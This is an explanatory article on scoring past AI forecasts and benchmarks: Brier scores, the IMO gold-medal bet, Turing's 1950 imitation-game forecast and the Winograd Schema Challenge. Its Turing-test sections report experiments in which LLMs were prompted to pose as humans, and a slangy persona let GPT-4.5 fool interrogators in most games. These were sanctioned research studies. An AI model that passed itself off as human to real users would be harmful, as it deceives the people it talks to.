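# Using past AI predictions and old benchmarks to calibrate forecasts of AI progress

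## What it takes to check an AI forecast against the record

Calibrating forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means comparing old predictions and old tests with what AI systems later did, then using the comparison to judge new predictions. The record goes back to 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing forecast how well computers would imitate human conversation by about the end of the century. Since then, researchers, companies and hobbyists have predicted dates for many milestones, which are described achievements that an AI system either has or has not reached, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers have also built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and AI systems have beaten many of the benchmarks.

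People use this record to judge how fast AI has moved, or to judge how good a forecaster or forecasting method is. Judging speed takes only a milestone and the date a system reached it, whether or not anyone predicted it. Judging a forecaster or method takes a fair number of predictions made in advance, with probabilities attached. These two uses are easy to confuse. For example, a milestone that arrives ten years before one person expected it is solid evidence about the speed of AI, but weak evidence about how well that person forecasts.

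The second purpose deserves more attention than it has had. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a panel of experts rated how best to validate forecasts as the most important open question in the field.

### The parts of a checkable forecast

A large share of old forecasts can't be scored. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at the track record of predictions made ten or more years ahead and could learn little from it, in part because forecasters had worded so many of them loosely. One forecast from 1964 held that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". That could mean machines that do well only on IQ tests, machines that beat people at chess, or machines with general intelligence. The forecast came true in the 1990s if chess was enough, but failed if general intelligence was required.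 It also gave no probability, so we can't tell how surprised its author should have been by either outcome.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, disagreed about how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, to this happening at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The system had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits.

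To check a forecast, a reader needs an event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions that decide whether the forecast came true. The criteria are usually the hardest part. A form that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave its staff has blanks for the other three ("With X% confidence", "I predict that", "by time Y").

The olympiad forecast shows why. In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that a Google model had solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit. The contest's coordinators graded the answers and gave them 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. OpenAI's model earned the same score on the same five problems, and according to Willison's note on the Google announcement, both models failed problem 6, which was meant to be the hardest.

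Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. He had thought both this and gold unlikely, but an AI won gold and the hardest problem went unsolved. He had explained that he was more confident that the hardest problems would be very hard for machines, and that he gave gold a higher probability because a lucky year might offer several problems that suit a computer. Someone who scores only one of these forecasts will conclude either that he misjudged AI mathematics or that he judged it well, depending on which one they pick.

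A small change in the conditions can also change the probability a lot. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that if an AI could attempt any past olympiad at any time, the event "would get a much much higher probability". Even the careful version could be disputed. When OpenAI announced its result, one reader of the original post thought it did not meet the strict terms but called it close to a win for Yudkowsky.

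One partial remedy is to agree on a named judge in case the parties dispute the outcome, as the two bettors did in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Another is to forecast something public. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected one or more companies to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had created artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Anyone can look up whether a company made the claim, but it is much harder to settle whether the claim is true. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere mentions a colleague who knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" in use.

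Checking a forecast is still difficult with an AI judge. For *Hurtling through 2026*, a check of milestone forecasts, the writer asked two AI models about a milestone involving games made from a one-paragraph prompt. Both thought it had probably been met, citing games whose makers advertise them as almost entirely AI-made. The writer suspected that most of those games had taken more human work than writing one paragraph.

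### Accuracy, calibration and bias

Weather forecasters developed most of the vocabulary for checking forecasts, because they can compare theirs with the outcome every day. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, measures it by comparing the average forecast with the average outcome. A forecaster who habitually expects AI milestones too early is biased in this sense.

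An early example has all three. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau tabulated 85 forecasts of rain in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*:

| Stated probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

The forecasters were poorly calibrated and overestimated the chance of rain. When they were nearly sure it would rain, it did so only half the time. But it rained more often when they gave higher probabilities, so Brier could advise them to adjust the probabilities they gave. Using an old record to correct a new AI forecast relies on the same idea.

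Forecasts can be unbiased on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose someone gives ten events a 90% chance and another ten a 10% chance, and five in each group happen. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50%, so there is no bias, but the calibration is very poor because both groups of events happened half the time.

Calibration can only be judged over a set of forecasts. Christiano's 8% was wrong in the everyday sense, because he thought the gold medal unlikely and it happened. But events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 8% still happen about one time in twelve, so this one result doesn't show that he was poorly calibrated. A single outcome can only refute a forecast of 0% or 100%. Even ten forecasts are too few to judge calibration well. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events, exactly seven will happen only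 about 27% of the time, and five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. Ten AI milestones provide even less evidence than ten unrelated events, because a single advance in method can lead to several at once.

A count of hits is hard to interpret without knowing how confident the forecasters were. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and by August 2026 one of the five it had settled was a hit. That is a very poor result if the five people were each 90% sure, but it is what we should expect if they each meant 20%. We can't tell which from the ledger without probabilities. Choosing the loudest predictions probably also favors bold ones.

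### The Brier score

Brier's paper also supplied the most common way to put a number on accuracy. Write the probability as a number between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, take the difference and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better and 0 is perfect. Someone who gives 30% to an event that happens pays (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Had the event not happened, the cost would have been (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. A constant 50% costs 0.25 whatever happens, because both (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² come to 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2. Halving it gives the modern scale, which all the figures here use.)

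| Stated probability | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them, as Brier put it, "is fooling nobody but himself". If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, her expected penalty for saying 30% is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. It rises to 0.30 if she says 0% and 0.25 if she says 50%, and any number other than 30% gives her a higher expected penalty.

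On the gold medal question, Christiano's 8% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% earned 0.71. Both were far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have earned. These scores fairly describe how the two forecasts did on that question, but they are only weak evidence of how well either man forecasts in general.

Christiano proposed a different way to keep score, using the ratio of their probabilities. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so if it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If it didn't happen, Christiano would gain a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Some readers thought a doubling was far too much for one question that neither had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

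### From a date to a probability

AI forecasts often come as dates, such as "50% by 2030". A checker can score such a forecast before 2030, because a person who holds that view must also hold some view about earlier years. The checker can work out that earlier view by making an assumption about how the probability rises over time.

Suppose someone said at the start of 2020 that a milestone had a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2030. By the start of 2027, seven tenths of that period has passed. If the probability builds up evenly, it has reached 35% by then. If instead the chance of arrival is the same in each year that the milestone has not yet arrived, the figure is 1 − 0.5^0.7, or about 38%. If the milestone has not arrived by the start of 2027, the forecast's squared error is 0.12 on the first assumption and 0.15 on the second. If it has arrived, the error is 0.42 or 0.38. The milestone's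 absence is mild evidence in the forecaster's favour, since the forecaster thought it more likely than not that it would take longer.

Checking a forecast takes fewer assumptions when it gives probabilities for more dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's answer to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) stood at one point in 2025 at 25% by 10 January 2026, 50% by 16 April 2027 and 75% by 19 May 2030. A straight line between the first two points gives about 43% by the start of December 2026. The squared error of that forecast is 0.18 if no system has met the question's conditions by then and 0.32 if one has. The checker also has to record when the forecast was read, because the community's answer changes. At the end of October 2025, the median date was 17 October 2027, six months later than the one above.

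Shortcuts in converting a forecast into a probability can distort its score. Levermore (2023) checked a survey that asked AI researchers for the years by which various milestones had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. He judged the answers at 5.5 years and rounded down to the nearest stated probability. An answer of 10% within 3 years and 50% within 10 therefore counted as 10%, while linear interpolation would give 24%. For that answer, rounding raises the squared error from 0.58 to 0.81 if the milestone had arrived and lowers it from 0.06 to 0.01 if it hadn't. Levermore acknowledged that the method makes the researchers look more conservative than they were.

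### Baseline forecasts

A forecaster's score means little without something to compare it with. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin, as Muehlhauser points out, or accurate by predicting clear skies over the Sahara. So people who check forecasts compare them with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should be able to beat. Weather scientists call the improvement over this baseline "skill".

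A forecaster with no knowledge can get a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 by answering 50% to every question, or about 0.33 by picking probabilities at random between 0 and 100%. When Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his own predictions in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he got 0.22 and called it slightly better than chance.

But a score of 0.25 can be far too easy to beat. If an event happens 10% of the time, saying 10% every time scores 0.09 and takes no insight into any particular case. Brier's paper includes a worked example of ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. The forecaster scored 0.095, less than half of that, which shows real skill. The long-run frequency of rain, which would have been available in advance, was 20%. He beat that too, since forecasting it every time would have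 scored 0.22.

For AI, the two most useful baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". The second can be surprisingly accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that in 1995 the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

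A forecaster who always predicts "no change" can score well while missing a real risk. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. In every quiet year, a forecaster who says 0% gets a perfect score, while one who correctly says 2% gets a small penalty. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, their average penalties are 0.0200 and 0.0196, which are almost equal even though only the second forecaster had the risk right. A long record of beating others by predicting that nothing will happen is therefore weak evidence of skill in a field where people mostly want to know about the exceptions.

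### Benchmarks as evidence

Benchmarks give forecasters ready-made resolution criteria, since a forecast such as "at least 80% on this test by June" leaves little room for dispute. They also measure progress when nobody made a forecast, but they can mislead in their own ways.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates systems. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, which makes it difficult to follow progress over long periods, as Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) noted in *Measurement in AI Policy*. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

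Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. At the 2019 workshop that Mishra and colleagues summarise, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts warned that claims of "human-level performance" always concern scores on narrow tests. In his example, a person asked for another name for "Father Chrostmas" will easily answer Santa Claus despite the misspelling, while language systems of that time with high benchmark scores had a reasonable chance of getting it wrong.

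The olympiad results differ a good deal in elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, but experts had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model read the problems in plain English and finished within the contest's time limit, though Luong and Lockhart say their team had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on olympiad questions. Christiano's terms included the time limits, so the 2024 systems could not have counted, whatever their score.

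## Turing's 1950 forecast and the experiments that tested it

Turing's forecast was about the imitation game, which most people now call the Turing test. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduced it as a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place.

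Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers, with a storage capacity of about 10^9, to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. The 70% is the interrogator's chance of being right. Turing gave no probability for the forecast itself, so we can't calculate a Brier score for it. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time, so the forecast could come true even if interrogators did much better than chance, as long as they were wrong in at least 30% of games.

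Turing explained some of the reasoning behind his forecast. He measured storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which we would now give in bits. The Manchester computer had about 165,000 bits, and his forecast required about 6,000 times as many. He cited estimates of 10^10 to 10^15 bits for the brain, leaned towards the low end, and supposed that most of this stores visual memories. He thought machines were already fast enough, so the remaining problem was writing the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. They would write 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1 × 10^9, digits, which matches his storage figure. He hoped for a faster method and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

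### His other two predictions

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) argues that this restates the forecast about the game, and that the 30% error rate is a rough numerical description of the culture Turing expected.

Two years later Turing sounded much less optimistic. In the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), the mathematician Max Newman brought up a contest with "no questions barred", and Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* and calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass his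 test around 2000.

The two dates are compatible if fooling three in ten interrogators for five minutes is much easier than competing well in an unrestricted contest. But the 1950 game already allowed questions on almost any subject, so Turing may have become more cautious.

### What Turing left open

Turing didn't write an experimental protocol. Gonçalves finds four different pairings of players in Turing's 1950 paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Turing also didn't say how many interrogators to use or how to choose them, beyond calling them "average". In the radio discussion, he added that they should not be experts on machines. He also replaced the single interrogator with a jury that questions one hidden player at a time, and required the machine to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

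*Who are you?* (2026) and *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) both point out that Turing never offered 70% as a pass mark. His standard was whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with a man who pretends to be a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland argued, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, that the man and woman are in the game to provide this comparison. Recent experimenters have mostly used a simpler bar of 50%, the point at which interrogators do no better than chance. A machine that wins 35% of its games therefore fulfils Turing's forecast but fails the test by that bar.

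### Attempts before 2025

ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, imitates a psychotherapist by following simple rules. The Loebner Prize, a regular contest that began in 1991, rewarded the chatbot that best imitated a person. Temtsin and colleagues report that jurors in the early contests could discuss only one topic, which the hidden player chose, and ranked the players by how human they seemed instead of identifying each as human or machine. The organisers later added a silver medal for convincing half the jury and, from 2004, used the three-player game. The contest last ran in 2019, and no chatbot ever won the silver medal.

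The organisers of a contest in London announced in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test for the first time. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. The Conversation reported that the organisers required a chatbot to convince 30% of the judges. Temtsin and colleagues object that this turns Turing's forecast into a pass mark. They add that judges may have been more tolerant of poor answers because they thought they were talking to a foreign child.

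These are good reasons not to call the result a pass. But 30% is the right threshold for scoring the forecast, and 10 out of 30 exceeds it. One could say that, taken literally, the forecast came true in 2014, fourteen years late. Thirty verdicts are weak evidence, though. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* reports that the same chatbot scored 25% in 2008 and 29% in 2012. A chatbot that fools 25% of judges in the long run will still fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five.

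Large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from very large collections of it, did better. In an online game called Human or Not, more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or an LLM. *Who are you?* reports that players facing a bot recognised it only 60% of the time. This is below Turing's 70%, but the chats were shorter than his five minutes, and each player had only one partner, so a player who called everyone human would misidentify every bot.

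### Jones and Bergen's experiments

In three-player games with earlier LLMs, interrogators correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) got a very different result in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released their five-minute experiments in 2025 and later added a fifteen-minute one.

The interrogator sees a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and knows that exactly one is human. After exchanging messages with both for up to five minutes, the interrogator decides which one is human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. After exclusions, there were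 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested two LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied recent news and the instructions that the human players had received. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this character in a pilot study of five prompts and seven models. To check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent, they also included ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, which received only the plain prompt.

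| System | Games won against undergraduates | Games won against Prolific workers | All games won | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

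When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators chose it over the real person in almost three out of four games, and its score was significantly above 50% in both groups. Llama with the persona scored about the same as the human players.

GPT-4.5 meets Turing's threshold even without the persona. It won 36% of its games, so interrogators were right 64% of the time, which is under his 70%. This is well short of parity with a human, and the margin over the required 30% is not very secure, since the same system won only 28% against the undergraduates alone. The persona results don't depend on the choice of interrogators in this way. Even Llama won 45% against undergraduates, far above 30%.

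ELIZA's score also shows that 30% is a low threshold. The 1960s program won 20 of its 73 games with Prolific workers, and two more wins would have put it over Turing's figure. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. People in 2000 had never talked to a polite modern chatbot and would have judged ELIZA differently, so its 2025 score doesn't tell us how it would have done then.

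For the fifteen-minute experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 Prolific workers and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. Llama and ELIZA had each won about ten percentage points more of their five-minute games against Prolific workers, so the extra time may have helped interrogators somewhat, but they still did no better than chance against either LLM.

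### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues argued that a faithful test shouldn't have a time limit, since Turing put the five minutes in his forecast and not in the rules of the game. They ran 37 games at a New Zealand university with GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, and all but one interrogator correctly identified the machine. They had prompted the model to answer formally and in no more than two sentences, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that worked for Jones and Bergen. The failure could be due to the model, the prompt or the extra time.

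A later experiment makes time look less important. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 three-player games in Finnish, again without a time limit, and expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail. The judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is small, but the judges' true accuracy was probably no higher than about two thirds. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but in that time judges asked only about five questions and also had to answer another player's.

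ChatGPT 5.2 also wrote its own prompt, after reading the game description given to human players. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the earlier models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish result suggests that a newer model can do both, at least when asked to plan first.

All of this holds only for typed conversation. Turing had players type so their voices would not give them away, and voices can still do so. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogues and found that human judges were right 73% of the time.

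### A verdict on each clause

| What Turing predicted | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| About fifty years, so around 2000 | First strong evidence in 2025 | About 25 years too early |
| Storage of about 10^9 bits | About 6.5 × 10^12 bits for Llama-3.1-405B | Too low by a factor of about 6,500, on present evidence |
| An average interrogator | Students and paid online workers | Roughly met |
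| Five minutes of questioning | LLMs with the persona passed at five and at fifteen minutes | Met |
| No more than 70% right | 27% with the persona, 64% without | Met |
| Talk of thinking machines goes uncontradicted by 2000 | Still disputed in 2025 | At least 25 years too early |
| At least 100 years with no questions barred (1952) | A model passed without a time limit in 2026 | Probably at least 26 years too late |

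The error of 25 years depends on which experiment we accept. It would be 14 years with Goostman and 23 with Human or Not, whose results came out in 2023. Turing also forecast what people would be *able* to program, and nobody ran Jones and Bergen's exact design on every earlier model, so programs may have been able to pass somewhat before the experiments showed it. But his forecast was too early on any of these dates. If we take 2025, progress that he expected to take 50 years took 75, which gives a pace multiplier (actual speed divided by forecast speed) of about 0.67. This seems quite good for a forecast made when computers held 165,000 bits.

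Turing's storage forecast was much less accurate. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At 16 bits each, they take up 6.48 × 10^12 bits, about 6,500 times Turing's figure. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they would take up about 1,600 times his figure. We can't make the same calculation for GPT-4.5, the best performer, because OpenAI hasn't published its size.

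Turing's hardware forecast of 10^9 bits was accurate. That is 125 megabytes, about the working memory of an ordinary home computer in 2000. He appears to have been wrong that this would be enough to play the imitation game well. The success of a large program doesn't prove that a small one can't succeed, and someone may yet fit a good player into 125 megabytes. But ELIZA is the only system Jones and Bergen tested that we know would fit.

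He was also wrong that machines were already fast enough. Llama does at least 405 billion multiplications for every word or piece of a word it writes. A computer doing a million multiplications a second, far more than any machine could do in 1950, would take more than four days to do that many. But he was right that teaching a machine would work better than employing sixty programmers for fifty years.

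The prediction about language is the hardest to score because Turing gave no criteria for resolving it. Google calls its olympiad system Deep Think, and few people would object to the name. But someone who seriously claims that a machine thinks can still expect an argument. Temtsin and colleagues wrote their paper partly to rebut such claims, and Jones and Bergen don't conclude that the models that passed their test are intelligent. If Gonçalves is right that Turing meant his two predictions for the end of the century as one, only part of it has happened, because machines now win the game but people still disagree about whether machines think.

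Turing's 1952 estimate already looks too pessimistic, whereas his 1950 forecast was too optimistic. In 1952 he said that a machine would not stand any chance in the game for a hundred years, which means before 2052. In 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 did as well as people in a game where judges could ask anything for as long as they liked. Expert interrogators might do better than those judges, but Turing had ruled out any chance of a machine succeeding this early.

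### Does the test reward tricks?

Critics often complain that the imitation game measures skill at pretending. Turing did not mind this. In one of his sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. In the radio discussion he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Proudfoot thinks this would include posing as a foreigner, as Goostman did, though she too denies that Goostman passed.

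Jones and Bergen's results lend support to the critics. GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, despite being much more capable. Giving GPT-4.5 a character to play doubled its score without changing its knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. They often based their verdicts on style, which can mislead. In the Finnish games, judges who relied on language cues, such as slang or missing commas, were wrong more often than right.

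Gonçalves defends the game by arguing that critics take it too literally. He reads it as a thought experiment and "imitation" as a term from Turing's mathematics, where one computer imitates another by reproducing its behaviour. He points out that in 1951 Turing described arranging a machine's experiences to produce a planned result as "a gross form of cheating". He concludes that nobody has ever run a real Turing test and that a valid player can't have special preparation, which would rule out the persona prompt.

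This rule is hard to apply to Turing's forecast, however. He wrote about programming computers *to make them play* the game, which sounds like special preparation, and he proposed waiting until the end of the century to do the experiment. The persona should count when scoring his prediction.

Jones and Bergen defend the persona on other grounds. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that an LLM without any would admit to being an AI. They also argue that tricks alone can't win a three-player game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is trying to seem human. But if interrogators rely on style, a machine with a well-chosen style can beat a person who received no advice about style, which weakens the second argument. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act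 like an introverted 19-year-old.

An older objection, which doesn't depend on deception, came in 1956 from the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy. They imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply to everything an interrogator could say. It would pass by looking up answers, and presumably it wouldn't think. Copeland replies that this only refutes a definition of thinking, which Turing said he was not offering. As a practical test, the game only has to work for machines that someone could build. If each word of a fifty-word message could be any of just ten words, there would be 10^50 possible messages to store, while Llama has fewer than 10^13 bits. LLMs therefore aren't looking up whole conversations in a table.

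Failing the game is even weaker evidence about intelligence than passing it. Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason, and GPT-4o's score fits this well. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game mainly tests how humanlike a system seems to its judges, so it measures intelligence poorly. Long before LLMs could win the game, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing it with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was meant to be impossible to pass with tricks.

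## The Winograd Schema Challenge and SWE-bench Verified: old tests, new systems

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that the Turing test requires a machine to deceive people by pretending to be someone else, and that free conversation lets it dodge questions with jokes and changes of subject. Judges may also disagree about the result after reading the same transcript. Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems, provided that answering them requires understanding them.

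### How a schema works

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it's too big. Asked what is too big, a program should answer the trophy. If we replace "big" with "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. A test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. Any clue elsewhere in the sentence, such as word order, points to the same answer in both versions, so a program that relies on it will be right only half the time.

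Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude questions that a program could answer from word associations. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar zoomed by a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck solved the problem.

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" predicted that a successful system would need knowledge of things like space, time and emotions, and the ability to reason with it. Its strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking. Its preferred claim was weaker, that such a system would be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.

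### From guessing to 90%

In 2016, the software company Nuance sponsored a contest in New York with a $25,000 prize. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz's *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* describes a first round of 60 pronoun questions, taken mostly from existing books and articles, and a second round of true Winograd schemas. A winner had to score at least 90% in both and come within five percentage points of human performance.

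Four teams entered six systems. The best scored 58% and the worst 32%, while guessing would have earned 44%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*. No system qualified for the second round, so the organisers never used the true schemas. One organiser, Charlie Ortiz, said he didn't expect anybody to pass the next contest, which was planned for 2018 but never took place.

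Scores rose quickly soon afterwards. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected results on a standard set of 273 sentences:

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | A purpose-built language model | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
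| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without such training | 88.3% |

One way to test a language model on a schema is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and check which of the two sentences the model gives the higher probability. The jump in November 2019 came after researchers trained a model on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar questions that paid online workers wrote.

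A score of 90.1% is below the 92.1% that people scored on 143 of these sentences in one study, but above the 86.5% they scored on the set in another. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016), 21 people agreed with the intended answers to the contest's own materials 91% of the time. Some of the human "errors" may therefore be disagreements with the people who wrote the questions.

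### Memory, shortcuts or common sense?

Davis and Morgenstern had helped design the test, and in 2022 they and their co-authors declared it beaten. They also concluded that machines still lacked reliable common sense. They argued, in part, that programs could use shortcuts.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for these shortcuts in several ways. RoBERTa answered 89.7% of single sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only 79.4% of pairs. These figures are consistent with 28 errors in 28 different pairs out of 136, with the model giving the same answer twice in each failed pair, as if the changed word made no difference. However, errors scattered at random would also lower the score to about 80%, since 0.897² is 0.80, so the lower score is not much evidence of shortcuts.

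Their other experiment is more convincing. They removed most of each sentence and left only a fragment such as "because it is too large", with the trophy and the suitcase as possible answers. The model still chose correctly 65% of the time, so it must have picked up clues unrelated to the situation in the full sentence. But when they left out 37 sentences that other researchers had found solvable by word association, the model's score on the full sentences hardly changed, at 89.5%, so the known shortcuts explain only a little of its success.

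Contamination is another possible explanation, since the 273 sentences have been on the web for years. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) found 58% of them in one large public collection of training text. They reworded 100 of these old sentences and 100 WinoGrande sentences whose answers had never been public. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 70B fell from 88% to 66% on the old sentences and from 79% to 70% on the others. The extra 13-point drop on the old sentences is a very rough estimate of how much familiarity helped, because the samples were small and rewording also changed how the testers calculated the answers. That change may be why even the WinoGrande sentences became harder.

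Memorization can't fully explain the high scores either, because in June 2019 a system scored 89% on another collection, whose test questions came from unpublished schemas. The better explanation is that language models had become good at working out what pronouns refer to, and that this takes less common sense than the designers had thought.

Kocijan and colleagues say they made two mistakes about the Winograd Schema Challenge. They assumed that a machine would have to solve it the way people do, and they treated a small set of questions as a sample of common sense in general. For example, the schemas barely test knowledge of other people's beliefs or of practical crafts such as knitting.

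### Redefining a milestone after a machine reaches it

This can look like moving the goalposts. In 2016 Ortiz said that a convincing win would demonstrate "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge". Six years later, Kocijan and colleagues wrote that being able to solve the trophy sentence was not necessarily even progress towards the larger goal.

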